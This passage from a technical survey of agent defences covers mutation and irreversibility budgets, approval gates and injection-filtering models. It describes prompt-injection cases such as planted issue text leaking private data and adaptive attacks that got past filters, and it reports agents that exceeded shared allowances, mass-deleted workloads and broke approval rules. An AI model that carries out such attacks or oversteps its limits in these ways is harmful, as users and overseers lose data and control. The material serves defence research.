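Research on a wider group of workflows suggests that maintainers often leave such gaps. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) identified 881 GitHub Actions workflows in which untrusted text could reach an agent or the agent's output could reach later steps. Only 56 (6.4%) had an effective guard in the workflow itself. Guards built into the reusable component that ran the agent protected 335 (38.0%). Many of the vulnerable workflows relied on telling the agent to ignore injected instructions.

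Nobody appears to have published a test of how many attacks GitHub's caps, protected files or scan stop. The closest evidence is a flaw that the security company Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. Text planted in a public issue could make a workflow with read access to the organisation's private repositories reveal private data in a public comment, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) and SecurityWeek. A cap of one comment would not prevent such a leak, because a single comment can expose the data. Restricting what the agent can read is a better remedy, since a mutation budget doesn't count reads.

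### A budget that follows the delegation

GitHub's caps apply to the run as a whole and do not give each sub-agent its own share. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a budget that can only shrink as it passes from parent to sub-agent. Muruaga, an independent researcher, published the proposal that August with a Python prototype.

In this design, every tool call goes through a gateway outside the model. The gateway keeps a signed record of which resources and types of action each agent is allowed, which combinations of actions are forbidden, and the purpose of the task. The record also includes a budget that limits delegation depth, cumulative damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, work across domains, and computing cost.

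The damage ceiling is the one that works as a risk-weighted mutation budget. Each resource has a cost between 0 and 1, and using it adds that cost to a running total. When an agent starts a sub-agent, the gateway sets the sub-agent's limits in three ways:

- The sub-agent's scope (the resources it may use) is the overlap between the parent's scope and the scope defined for the sub-agent's role.
- Its ceiling is no higher than the parent's.
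- Its account starts with everything the parent has already spent.

Muruaga calls the largest damage within an agent's reach its "maximal blast radius", and defines it as a set of resources, not a single number. In simplified notation, for an agent p:

reachable(p) = scope(p) ∩ {r : cost(r) ≤ ceiling(p) − spent(p)}

An agent can therefore reach a resource r only if r is within its scope and costs no more than the agent has left. The theorem states that delegation cannot enlarge this set:

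reachable(sub-agent) ⊆ reachable(parent)

The proof takes one delegation at a time. The sub-agent's scope lies within the parent's. Its ceiling is no higher and its recorded spending is no lower, so it has no more budget left than the parent. Anything within the sub-agent's scope and remaining budget is therefore within the parent's too. The same reasoning applies when the sub-agent delegates again, so the result holds for a chain of any length.

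The theorem assumes that using a resource takes the same amount from the budget of every agent in the chain, and that the gateway works and records this use correctly. It also requires that the sub-agent's recorded use never fall below the parent's. This is simple if the parent waits for the sub-agent to finish. If the parent keeps working, the gateway has to add the parent's new use to the sub-agent's account as well, or the sub-agent could end up with more budget than its parent.

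If a parent passes on its full scope and ceiling, the sub-agent can reach everything the parent can. Muruaga's suggested default multiplies the ceiling by 0.7 at each delegation, which, according to the paper, makes the bound strictly decreasing. The ceiling does fall each time, but the set of reachable resources shrinks only when the lower ceiling excludes one of them.

### A worked example

Suppose a sub-agent has a ceiling of 0.6 and starts with 0.2 already spent, leaving 0.4. Its scope includes the project's test files, build configuration and deployment workflow. The table shows what it can reach before and after it edits the build configuration.

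| Resource | Cost | Before the edit (0.4 left) | After the edit (0.1 left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test file | 0.05 | Reachable | Reachable |
| Build configuration | 0.3 | Reachable | Out of reach |
| Deployment workflow | 0.5 | Out of reach | Out of reach |

Under Muruaga's accounting rule, the gateway adds an action's cost to the total before the action runs. The edit to the build configuration therefore raises the total from 0.2 to 0.5. The sub-agent then has enough budget left for two edits to test files, but it can't edit the build configuration again, even to correct a mistake. Editing the deployment workflow has a cost below the ceiling, so an agent that had used none of its budget could do it. Here, the parent's earlier actions have left too little of the budget.

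This example counts every edit against the budget. Muruaga does not specify whether a second edit to the same file should count again, which matters because coding agents often change a file, run the tests and change it again. Eight edits to one test file would use the whole 0.4. GitHub avoids the problem by counting the files in the finished patch, so repeated edits to one file count once.

If the parent has a ceiling of 0.6 and has used 0.2, the default reduction lowers the sub-agent's ceiling to 0.42 and leaves it 0.22, which is too little to edit the build configuration. A sub-agent one level further down has 0.094 left, enough for one edit to a test file, and the next has less than 0.006, too little for any edit. A developer who expects several levels of delegation would need a higher starting ceiling or a smaller reduction.

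### Sub-agents working in parallel

The theorem compares agents along one chain, but a parent may start several sub-agents at once. In the example, if two sub-agents each receive a copy of the remaining balance of 0.4, they could bring the total to 1.0, including the 0.2 already used. This would exceed the ceiling of 0.6 without contradicting the theorem, because each sub-agent stays within its own limits.

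The default reduction only partly closes the gap. Two sub-agents with 0.22 each could bring the total to 0.64, and three could bring it to 0.86.

To check for forbidden combinations, Muruaga requires the gateway to consider concurrent agents' requests one at a time, so that one sub-agent cannot read a secret while another sends it out. But the paper does not state that parallel sub-agents share one damage balance. A single balance for the whole task would prevent them from jointly exceeding the task's limit.

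### What the experiments tested

Muruaga tested the prototype on 3,154 cases, but few of them involved the budget. In 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight delegations, some agents tried to exceed their scope or exhaust a budget. The prototype gave the expected answer every time, allowing 23 and refusing 76. This suggests that the code follows the rules, but the tests did not measure how much harm an attacker could do within them.

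The main results come from three public benchmarks of attacks on agents. In the AgentDojo tests, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker already controlled the model. The other two benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, used fixed cases without a live model.

| Benchmark and type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
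|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, disruptive | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, stealthy | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo, sending data outside | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The damage budget appears to have contributed little to these reductions. Muruaga lists which checks blocked each type of AgentDojo attack, and the budget is not among them. Most were blocked by the check against the task's purpose and the list of forbidden combinations, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside. When one forbidden pair was missing from the list, 39.9% of the attempted data thefts in InjecAgent succeeded. Muruaga ran no test with only the budget switched off, so the share of attacks that only the budget would catch is unknown.

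The direct harm cases in InjecAgent mostly got through because they needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take. In AgentDojo, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded, and in 14 of those the malicious action was of the same type as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. Similarly, a sub-agent that fixes the date parser and alters the release settings makes two edits of the same type. The gateway could tell them apart only if someone had specified which files the task needs.

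The protection also made the agent less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 13.9 percentage points fewer AgentDojo tasks when the gateway refused every action that needed approval. When a simulated person approved those actions, the drop was 8.6 points. The attack tests on AgentDojo used a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models might show a smaller drop, but the bigger limitation is that AgentDojo covers office work, banking, travel and Slack, so its results don't show how often the gateway would stop a coding agent from finishing legitimate work.

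Muruaga also designed attacks with full knowledge of the system. The gateway blocked 23 of 24 variants, including an attempt to make three transfers with a budget of two. The other variant split its steps between two sessions and got through because the gateway's record covers only one session. GitHub's caps have a similar gap between runs. Muruaga acknowledges that no outside team has attacked the system.

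### Who decides what a change costs

The model has no say in the costs. Whoever runs the infrastructure assigns them before the agents start. Muruaga's default formula is:

cost = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Here, "scope" means how many people or systems a change affects. Each of the three ratings runs from 0 to 1. Muruaga's examples include a calendar entry at 0.14, a customer's personal record at 0.72 and a production database at 0.88. None of the examples is a source file, and source files are harder to rate because their effects depend on what later runs them.

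Suppose the deployment workflow's owner rates it 0.6 for scope and 0.5 for sensitivity. Version control can restore the file, so the owner might rate its irreversibility at only 0.1. An edit would then take 0.38 from the budget, and the sub-agent with 0.4 left could make it. But the workflow also publishes releases, and users may install a bad release before anyone notices. With an irreversibility rating of 0.9, the edit would take 0.70, which is more than the full ceiling. The 0.5 in the worked example corresponds to an irreversibility rating of 0.4. All three ratings satisfy Muruaga's formula, but the 0.1 rating allows the edit that the budget is meant to prevent.

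Muruaga suggests deriving the costs and the session's ceiling from assessments organisations already have, such as asset classifications and analyses of what a failure would cost the business. These may help with databases and customer records, but probably few organisations have rated the individual files in a repository. GitHub's list of protected names is cruder but needs almost no work from the maintainer.

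### Small changes that do great harm

The main objection to mutation budgets is that any budget large enough for the legitimate task also allows one harmful line, such as the planted edit to the release settings. The data leak through a single comment and the one-step attacks in InjecAgent show that this is a practical problem.

Defenders of budgets can reply that how much of the budget a change uses should depend on what it touches. In the worked example, the sub-agent's budget is enough for eight edits to test files but not for a single edit to the deployment workflow. This is a good answer when the harmful edit is in a file that the task doesn't need.

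Delegation makes the reply stronger. An agent preparing a release may have good reason to edit the release settings, so its budget has to allow that. A sub-agent fixing a failed test doesn't need the same budget. If the gateway gives the sub-agent a smaller one, the theorem guarantees that it can't recover the difference by starting a sub-agent of its own.

The reply fails when the harmful edit is in the file that the task is about. A subtle flaw introduced into the date parser has the same cost as a correct fix, because the cost is set per file, whatever the agent writes in it. Raising the parser's cost would block both. Test files can also be more dangerous than a cost of 0.05 implies if the release process runs them on a machine that holds credentials.

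If changing a file would use more than the entire budget, that file is forbidden, as GitHub's protected files are by default. The running total is useful only for changes that are acceptable a few at a time but not in bulk, such as repeated edits to build configuration.

Catching a single bad line depends a lot on the patch's reviewer. A low cap may help the reviewer even when it doesn't block the attack, because a planted line is easier to notice among five changed files than among the hundred that GitHub allows by default.

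## A shared budget for irreversible actions

Budgets that shrink from parent to sub-agent, as in Muruaga's design, do not stop parallel sub-agents from jointly overspending. Heng (2026) proves in *Global Coherence* that this can happen with any shared budget that agents check separately. For instance, if two agents share a budget of 10, each may validly spend 6, for a total of 12.

Heng also tested this with language models. A planner, an executor and a verifier worked on a task from TeamBench, a benchmark for teams of agents, with an allowance of 20 command runs for the whole team. They exceeded the allowance in all five trials. When the harness showed them the running total, they still exceeded it in four out of five. When the harness kept the count itself and refused the 21st command, they never exceeded it, and average progress on the task did not fall. Five trials per arrangement is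 a small sample, and every command counted equally towards the allowance, however harmful.

One remedy is to divide the budget in advance, so that each agent gets 5. This keeps the total within the limit, but an agent that needs 6 has to stop at 5 even if the other needs none. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, September 2026) proposes a single account that every agent in an organisation draws on.

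### What counts as irreversible, and what it costs

Some designs classify actions as either reversible or irreversible. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), an action is irreversible if the software running the agent cannot restore the earlier state by itself. Sending an email is irreversible by this test, and so is deleting a file from a remote store that the software doesn't control. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) instead uses five classes, based on the means of recovery that the operator has declared.

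Mohammadi and Bindschaedler treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. They charge each action against the budget for the loss that would remain after every available refund, repair or cancellation. A draft order that the agent can cancel uses almost none of the budget, while a signed long-term contract uses a lot. Because the outcome is uncertain, they use a pessimistic estimate of that loss, normally the 95th percentile.

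Their example is a company with 50 purchasing agents. If an order is worth v and the company can recover a fraction r of it, the remaining loss is v × (1 − r). In their simulation r averages 0.75, so the average loss is a quarter of the order's value. The 95th percentile is 0.52 of the value, which gives a charge of

c = 0.52 × v.

A $15,000 order therefore loses $3,750 on average but takes $7,800 from the budget.

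As with Muruaga's costs, the agent does not set the charge for an action. A trusted registry identifies the type of action from the tool, the service it calls and the form of the request, and a pricing service calculates the charge. A hijacked agent can propose a non-refundable transfer, but it can't lower the charge by labelling the transfer refundable. If the registry cannot identify an action, it applies the matching type with the highest charge.

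Financial losses are easy to budget for because they have a natural unit. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, describes damage that is harder to measure. If an agent makes a change without the review board approval it needed, someone can reset the record afterwards, but the change was still made without approval. Khurdi counts this as irreversible even though the tool that made the change can undo it.

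### Reserving the loss before the action runs

The ledger works much like a hotel's hold on a credit card. For each proposed action:

1. The pricing service calculates the charge c.
2. The ledger checks three balances: the agent's, that of the workflow (the larger job the agent belongs to) and the organisation's. In each, the amounts already reserved and spent, plus c, must not exceed the budget.
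3. If any balance is too low, the ledger refuses the action. Otherwise it reserves c in all three.
4. The action runs, and the ledger confirms the charge. If the agent cancels the action or someone successfully compensates for it, the ledger releases the money.

The ledger checks the budget and reserves the amount in one indivisible step. In Heng's example, the first agent's 6 would already be reserved when the second agent made its request, so the ledger would reject it.

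Once the budget is used up, the ledger blocks every action that draws on it until the budget refills. It can also escalate to a person, who may approve a limited number of further actions. These count against a separate, audited account, so approving them does not raise the ordinary budget. The design also allows gentler steps as the balance falls, such as grouping approval requests or blocking low-value work first.

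### The simulations

The results depend on two quantities. R is the actual loss the organisation will tolerate in one time window ($250,000 per trading day in the example). B, the budget, is the largest total of charges the ledger will accept in that window. A run "overdraws" when actual losses that nobody approved exceed R.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated 300 runs for each setting. They used no language model, and random draws decided when an agent proposed a purchase and how much the company recovered. Normally, the 50 agents together propose about one purchase every 40 time steps. A supplier's price alert then prompts all of them to propose purchases, at a combined rate of about 2.5 per step for 50 steps, or about 125 in total.

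With only a $50,000 cap per purchase and a rate limit per agent, the fleet overdrew in every run, losing 2.4 times R on average. The same limits were safe with ten agents, but losses reached 48 times R with a thousand agents. With the shared ledger and B = R, none of the 300 runs overdrew, so the true overdraw rate is probably below 1.3%.

A circuit breaker, which stops all agents once losses reach R, did less well. Losses ended slightly above R even when the breaker detected them instantly, and at 2.2 times R when it detected them 50 steps late.

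The cost of the shared ledger is lost work:

- At B = R, all the routine purchases before the burst went through, but only 14% of the burst did.
- At B = R/2, 93% of routine purchases still went through.
- At B = 2R, more of the burst went through, but up to 33% of runs overdrew.

Each agent had a sensible, non-malicious reason to buy, but the ledger refused about six in seven purchases because their combined risk was too high. After the burst, routine purchases also stopped until the budget refilled. Letting a person approve up to 50 further actions per window restored activity after the burst to 93%, but added $75,000 of exposure. The simulation left out refunds, which would have returned money to the budget, so it probably overstates the lost work.

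At B = R, actual losses averaged only 0.48 times R, because the ledger charges 0.52 of an order's value and the company loses 0.25 of it on average. This margin leaves room for ordinary variation. At B = 2R, a full ledger corresponds to an average loss of 0.96 times R, and variation then takes many runs over the limit.

In one of the further tests involving attackers, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass the individual caps. The caps let all of it through, while the shared ledger let through $459,000. That is close to the $481,000 that a budget of $250,000 allows at 0.52 per dollar, so the attackers used nearly everything available. Limiting each principal (here, each agent) to 5% of B reduced the sum to $200,000, and the overall limit held against 40 colluding agents.

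An attacker can also harm other workflows by using up the shared budget. When one workflow went rogue, another completed only 48% of its work. Giving each workflow a nested sub-budget of 0.6 × B raised that to 89%. For coding agents, this supports giving each task its own sub-budget within the organisation's budget.

### Budgets that refill

A budget that refills lets work resume, but it also gives a patient attacker a new allowance. In one test, an attacker spread a campaign over three windows, and 72% of it got through because the budget reset each time. A single budget of 1.5R for the whole period either halted work or made no difference, according to Mohammadi and Bindschaedler.

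The resets also weaken the limit over short periods. An attacker can spend the whole budget just before a reset and again just after it, for a total of 2B within moments. A rolling window that counts whatever the agents spent in the past 24 hours would prevent this, but not the slower campaign.

*Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) recommends that every write count against a limit that refills over time. Malhotra, who works on Anthropic's internal build and test systems, describes an accident in which a clean-up agent's filter failed and matched everything. The agent deleted about 200 running workloads in 90 seconds, including long training jobs that may not have saved their progress. A neighbouring team then capped deletions per hour for each type of resource and each namespace (a separate area of the cluster). If the cap were 20 an hour, 200 deletions would take at least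 nine hours, long enough for someone to notice.

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because Malhotra does not rely on the ceiling alone. A person must also approve any action that the agent cannot undo or whose effects would be too severe. The team also sets alerts for unusual totals, since a ceiling only helps if someone acts in the time it allows.

Refilling the budget works well for mistakes that people can find and repair before the next refill. It works badly for a published release or a leaked password, because the harm remains after the budget refills. These should keep counting against the budget until a person has reviewed what happened, even though this will sometimes stop legitimate work.

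Malhotra adds that an agent that can choose its own name can get a new budget by changing it. A proxy outside the agent should therefore attach the identity, and any jobs the agent starts should inherit it. A shared ledger for sub-agents needs the same rule, or an agent could get more budget by starting another sub-agent.

### What holds when the prices are wrong

The ledger can guarantee that total charges stay within B only if it has reliable identities, a single consistent balance, charges from a trusted source and protection against counting the same request twice. Even then, it does not guarantee that actual losses stay within R, because that depends on how much each action is charged.

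When the simulation charged half the correct price, 32% of runs overdrew. This is close to the 33% at B = 2R, as expected, because halving every price doubles what the budget buys. The error does not show in the ledger, where the recorded total still looks safe. Overpricing is easier to notice, since the agents completed only 5% of the proposed purchases by value at four times the correct price. It is therefore better to start with prices that are too high. Accurate prices still help, since a ledger that distinguished refundable from final purchases allowed 1.8 times as much value as one that charged both at full value.

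Wrong labels do more damage. When the colluding agents' transfers were wrongly labelled refundable, 77% of runs overdrew the budget. The registry is meant to prevent this, so an error in the registry or in a tool's specification is as serious as a hijacked agent.

Charges that are right under normal conditions can also be too low during a crisis. In one test, the event that made every agent draw on the budget also reduced the average recovery from 75% to 25%. Each action then lost 0.75 of its value on average, well above the charge of 0.52, and 59% of runs overdrew the budget. Raising the charges during the burst helped only if it happened almost at once. A delay of five steps still left 39% of runs overdrawn, and a delay of ten was no better than doing nothing, probably because 2.5 proposals per step use up the budget in about seven steps.

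Some evidence suggests that such shared triggers are common. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, τ-bench and AgentDojo. Among AgentDojo runs that encountered the same planted instruction while doing different tasks, 84% on average produced the same external action. The agents in these runs weren't working together, but one poisoned README read by many sub-agents could have a similar effect.

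A percentile can also miss rare disasters. Suppose a command has a 4% chance of causing a $100,000 loss and is otherwise harmless. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so the ledger would let agents run it without limit, although 50 uses would lose $200,000 on average. With expected shortfall, which averages the worst 5% of outcomes, the ledger would charge $80,000 per use. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose the percentile because operators know it and it takes little compute to simulate, and they note that their design would also work with other measures. For software, where most deployments are harmless and a few are disastrous, expected shortfall seems the better choice.

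### Which actions deserve a charge

A ledger that scored every file read would be slow and would mostly record zeros. *SABER: Small Actions, Big Errors* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, December 2025) offers evidence for focusing on mutations instead. This SABER system is unrelated to the SABER benchmark by Hu and colleagues.

The study used τ-Bench, in which an agent uses tools to handle requests from airline or shop customers. It compared each run with a successful reference run, counting how many more or fewer state-changing steps the agent took, and did the same for read-only steps. On the airline tasks, each additional mismatch in state-changing steps cut the odds of success by 87% for GPT-5, 91% for Qwen3-Thinking and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the shop tasks, the reductions were 65%, 55% and 92%. (The abstract swaps the two Claude Sonnet 4 figures.) A mismatch in read-only steps cut the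 odds by between 1% and 19%. If an agent had an even chance of success, GPT-5's airline figures imply that a state-changing mismatch would lower that chance to about 12%, and a read-only one to about 49%.

This is weaker support for charging mutations to a budget than it appears. τ-Bench decides success largely by comparing the final database with the expected one, so an extra or missing change is bound to affect the result. The measure also compares only the number of changes, so an agent that cancels the wrong booking instead of the right one has a mismatch of zero. Finally, the measure predicts failed tasks, which are often harmless.

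SABER uses a second model to check whether each proposed tool call would change anything. If it would, the model describes the call and its effects in plain language and asks the user to confirm. Read-only calls run without interruption, so the user has to answer in only about one turn in six. SABER also reminds the agent of the relevant rules just before a change and shortens the earlier conversation to the parts that matter. After the user replies, the next action runs without another check, so unlike in OpenClaw, the user's approval isn't tied to the exact call.

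The researchers corrected errors in τ-Bench's tasks and tested both versions. The table gives the share of corrected tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Airline, without SABER | Airline, with SABER | Shop, without SABER | Shop, with SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

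The weakest model gained most from SABER. With it, Claude did slightly worse on the corrected shop tasks, and GPT-5 fell from 77.1% to 76.5% on the original ones. In separate tests with Qwen, confirmation alone raised airline results from 58.0% to 68.7%, and adding the reminders raised them to 78.7%. On the shop tasks, either measure alone did better than both together.

Another language model played the user throughout, so the results do not reflect the inattention that Anthropic found in people who answer many prompts. SABER's confirmation step is also untested on coding, because the researchers could use only the reminders on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. With the reminders, Qwen's score rose from 42.6% to 45.1%. All three models have since had successors.

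SABER supports a first division of actions, in which mutations count against the shared budget and reads do not. It does not help decide how much each mutation should count, since fixing the date parser and deleting a production database are both mutations.

### Pricing a repository

Nobody has yet tested the irreversibility budget with coding agents. A team testing it would first need a list of actions to count against it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* includes a useful list in its agent's standing instructions. The agent may edit local files and run tests freely, but should ask before it deletes branches, overwrites shared history, changes the build and release process, or posts anything that others can see.

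The price of each action then depends on the loss that remains after recovery:

| Action | How to recover | Loss that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the workspace | Restore the last commit | Work that nobody had committed |
| Overwrite a shared branch | Find the old commits in another copy | The time this takes, or the commits themselves |
| Change the release settings | Restore the old settings | The effects of any release made in between |
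| Publish a release | Withdraw it | Harm to users who already installed it |
| Post a password in a public comment | Delete the comment and change the password | Anything a reader did with it first |
| Delete production data | Restore a backup | Everything since that backup |

Recovery can also fail because of other sub-agents. If one sub-agent changes a file and another edits it afterwards, restoring the original erases both edits. *Can You Undo It?* leaves whoever deploys the agent to supply backups and guard against overwriting later work. An edit that is easy to reverse when one agent works alone may need to count more against the budget when ten share a repository.

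Suppose a company has ten sub-agents, each fixing a date parser in a different project, and all ten projects contain the same planted paragraph about release settings. The company measures losses in hours of engineering work and sets the shared budget B at 40. If the ledger counts a change to the release settings as 0.1 hours, like any other edit, all ten changes go through for a total of one hour. If it counts each change as 15 hours, it allows two and blocks the third, which would bring the total to 45. Ten separate budgets of 40 would allow all ten changes even at 15 hours each, so the shared budget helps here, provided someone has estimated the loss correctly.

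Shell commands are harder to budget for because the registry cannot determine a command's effects from its text. Under the rule for unknown actions, each command would deduct the largest amount that could apply, and a few test runs might use up the budget. Running the command in a sandbox first, as Caper does, would let the ledger base the deduction on the actual file changes. Effects outside the sandbox would still need an estimate.

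It is also unclear when the ledger should charge for an edit to the release settings. The edit does no harm until the release process runs, perhaps days later and without an agent. If the ledger charges only for publishing, it may charge nobody, or the developer who starts the release. Charging for the edit avoids this, but harmless edits to the settings would then incur high charges too.

Finally, the team would need data on losses. Purchase receipts show how much money came back, but a software team would have to rely on incident records and rehearsed recoveries. It would need to repeat each rehearsal, because an agent may cause damage in only some runs. Khurdi ran nine models repeatedly on the same office tasks, and none caused damage every time. The most capable, Claude Opus 4.6, broke an approval rule on one task in 5 of 32 runs, so a single test would have missed the problem 84% of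 the time. At that rate, a team would need about 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Hu and colleagues' benchmark could supply repeated runs in realistic projects, but its containers do not fully reproduce cloud permissions and long-running services, which are involved in many of the most serious losses.

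## Cleaning tool output before the agent reads it

Even if approvals and budgets block every harmful action, a sub-agent that has read a planted instruction may keep working on the attacker's request and never do its assigned task, such as fixing a date parser. A semantic firewall can prevent this by acting before the agent reads the text, but Claude Code's probe only adds a warning to suspicious text. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (October 2025), Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues tested a filter that rewrites the text instead.

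### A filter on each side of the tool

Their design uses two filters, each a language model with a short prompt. Neither needs special training, and both work with any agent.

The Minimizer checks what the agent sends to a tool. It receives the user's task, a description of the tool and the call's arguments, and returns only the arguments the tool needs. If the sub-agent searched the web for an error message and included an access key from the same log, the Minimizer should keep the message and drop the key.

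The Sanitizer receives the user's task and the tool's output, and removes any text meant to make the agent do something unrelated to the task. It writes out the rest in the original format, with a short explanation of what it removed. The agent receives only the cleaned text.

In the date-parser example, the Sanitizer would have to decide what to do with each part of the README:

| Part of the README | What the sub-agent should receive |
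|---|---|
| Description of the project | The same text |
| Commands for building the project and running its tests | The same text, because the task needs them |
| The maintainers' own steps for publishing a release | Unclear, because they are genuine but have nothing to do with the failing test |
| The planted paragraph about release settings | Nothing |

Removing the maintainers' release steps would do no harm here, but another sub-agent might need them. Like an approver, the Sanitizer needs the sub-agent's narrower task as well as the developer's request.

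### Attack success and task completion

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested the filters on AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench, InjecAgent and a version of τ-bench to which they added data-stealing attacks. The table shows the Sanitizer's results with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. InjecAgent does not measure whether the agent completes its task.

| Benchmark | Attack success: no filter | Attack success: Sanitizer | Tasks completed, no attack: no filter | Tasks completed, no attack: Sanitizer | Tasks completed under attack: no filter | Tasks completed under attack: Sanitizer |
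|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 74.1% | 50.0% | 69.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 67.5% | 16.3% | 72.8% | 64.3% | 68.8% | 63.4% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% | – | – | – | – |
| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0.0% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 47.4% | 63.9% |

They also tested Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of Qwen3, and the Sanitizer kept attack success on AgentDojo below 1% with all three. These results do not show how many more attacks it would stop when used with newer models, which resist many injections without help.

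The Minimizer was much less effective. Alone, it left attack success on AgentDojo at 18.2%, because it can stop data from leaving but not other harmful actions. Adding it to the Sanitizer brought no measurable gain in security and cut task completion to 58.4%. It also sometimes changed arguments instead of trimming them. In one travel task, it replaced the four hotels the agent had asked about with four different, famous ones. A coding agent's arguments include commands, file paths and the new text of a file, so a similar mistake could change the code itself.

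### Harmless text removed, and time added

Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that the Sanitizer missed 0.47% of attacks on AgentDojo and had no false positives, but their own examples include false positives. In one, a user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the Sanitizer judged it unsafe although it contained no injection. In another, the Sanitizer deleted a genuine account number because it did not match the one in the user's request. The prompt printed with these examples is stricter than the one they present as the Sanitizer prompt, so the examples and the false positive rate may come from different versions.

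The size of the drop in task completion is also uncertain. With the Sanitizer and no attack, the main results give 74.1% completion, but the appendix gives 67.7% for the same model and benchmark, so the drop is either 9 or 15 percentage points. The researchers found nine tasks that were less likely to succeed with the Sanitizer, and blamed the agent for seven of the failures and the Sanitizer for two. But they looked only at tasks that got worse. Random variation in the agent should help some tasks about as much as it hurts others, so an overall drop suggests that the Sanitizer's rewriting did some harm in more than two of the nine.

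Without attacks, the Sanitizer more than tripled the running time on AgentDojo, from 511 seconds to 1,697, and using both filters raised it to 2,384. CaMeL, a more elaborate defence that runs the agent's plan in a restricted interpreter, took 2.5 times as long as the Sanitizer on two sets of attacked tasks.

Much of the delay probably comes from writing the cleaned text out again, since the average output per task rose from 303 to 1,675 tokens (word fragments). Source files can be far longer than a bank statement, and a sub-agent may read dozens of them. Copying can also make edits fail, because many coding agents edit a file by quoting the exact lines to replace, and the quote won't match if the Sanitizer has altered even a space.

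### Flaws in the benchmarks

While testing the filters, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some of the benchmarks were misleading.

In AgentDojo, some injections replaced information that the task needed. One overwrote the amount and payee of the bill the agent was supposed to pay, so the agent failed even if it ignored the attack. Some of the scoring was also too rigid. An agent asked to send Alice a summary got no credit if she also received another message. Correcting these problems raised task completion under attack from 60.9% to 72.2% without any defence.

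On the original benchmark, the Sanitizer raised task completion by seven points under the attack used for this comparison. That gain disappeared on the corrected benchmark, where the agent completed 72.6% of tasks under attack with the Sanitizer and 72.2% without it. When there was no attack, the agent completed 67.1% with the Sanitizer and 82.0% without it. The Sanitizer still made the agent much safer, cutting attack success from 34.3% to almost zero.

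Agent Security Bench had a more serious flaw. It added the attacker's tool to the agent's plan whether or not the agent had chosen it, then counted any use of that tool as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate without a defence fell from 67.5% to 9.3%. The benchmark also judged task completion by which tools the agent called, so Llama scored 100% by calling all of them. The researchers advise against using Agent Security Bench or InjecAgent in future evaluations and recommend their corrected version of AgentDojo instead.

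### Attacks that adapt to the filter

The four benchmarks contain fixed attacks, many of them with the same recognisable wording and formatting. To test the Sanitizer harder, Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked the Slack tasks in AgentDojo in three stages, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed:

1. A standard AgentDojo attack had no success.
2. Seven templates that disguised the injection as trusted information succeeded in 12.5% of cases.
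3. A language model that revised the attack up to ten times, using feedback from the Sanitizer, succeeded in another 17.5%.

In total, 30% of the attacks succeeded against the Sanitizer. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections, let through 75.5%. The Sanitizer is clearly better, but 30% is hard to reconcile with the "perfect security" that the abstract claims for the fixed benchmarks. The attacking model had only ten revisions and a one-line description of the Sanitizer, so a more persistent attacker would probably have done better.

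Two of the successful attacks show how the Sanitizer can fail. In one, it let through an injection that posed as a verified request from the user. In the other, it identified some text as encoded and reported removing it, but had decoded the injection into plain English for the agent. A developer therefore can't rely on the Sanitizer's explanations as a record of what it removed.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks got past all twelve published defences they tested. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Munirathinam describes tests of a set of open-source detectors that he maintains. One detector, which looks for sudden changes in writing style, made no errors on a benchmark generated for the project but caught none of the 30 injections in a set of 50 business documents not used in its design. Another caught 19 of 20 attacks, but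 none after an attacker who knew its scoring rules reworded them.

The full set of detectors caught all 20 attacks adapted to beat the writing-style detector. This supports combining detectors, but the attacks weren't adapted to beat the others. The samples are small, and Munirathinam was testing his own software.

### Rules, a language model, or both

A filter does not have to use a language model. At SBSeg 2026, a Brazilian security conference, Quincozes, Souza and colleagues, in *Who Guards the Guard?*, compared four arrangements:

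- **No firewall.** Tool arguments and outputs pass through unchanged.
- **Fixed rules.** Ordinary code blocks forbidden file paths, web addresses and oversized arguments, and neutralises known injection phrases.
- **Language model.** A Minimizer and Sanitizer modelled on those of Bhagwatkar and colleagues check every call and its result.
- **Hybrid.** The rules run first, and a gate sends the text to the language model only if it matches certain suspicious patterns.

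They developed the rules and the gate alongside a first set of 19 attacks and 4 harmless cases. The four arrangements ran on this set with six guard models and two repetitions, for a total of 1,104 runs. They then froze the firewalls and wrote a second set of 42 new attacks and 20 harmless cases. The harmless cases were deliberately difficult and included, for example, security terms and quoted injections. The second set took 1,612 runs in total, with four guard models and three repetitions for the language model and the hybrid.

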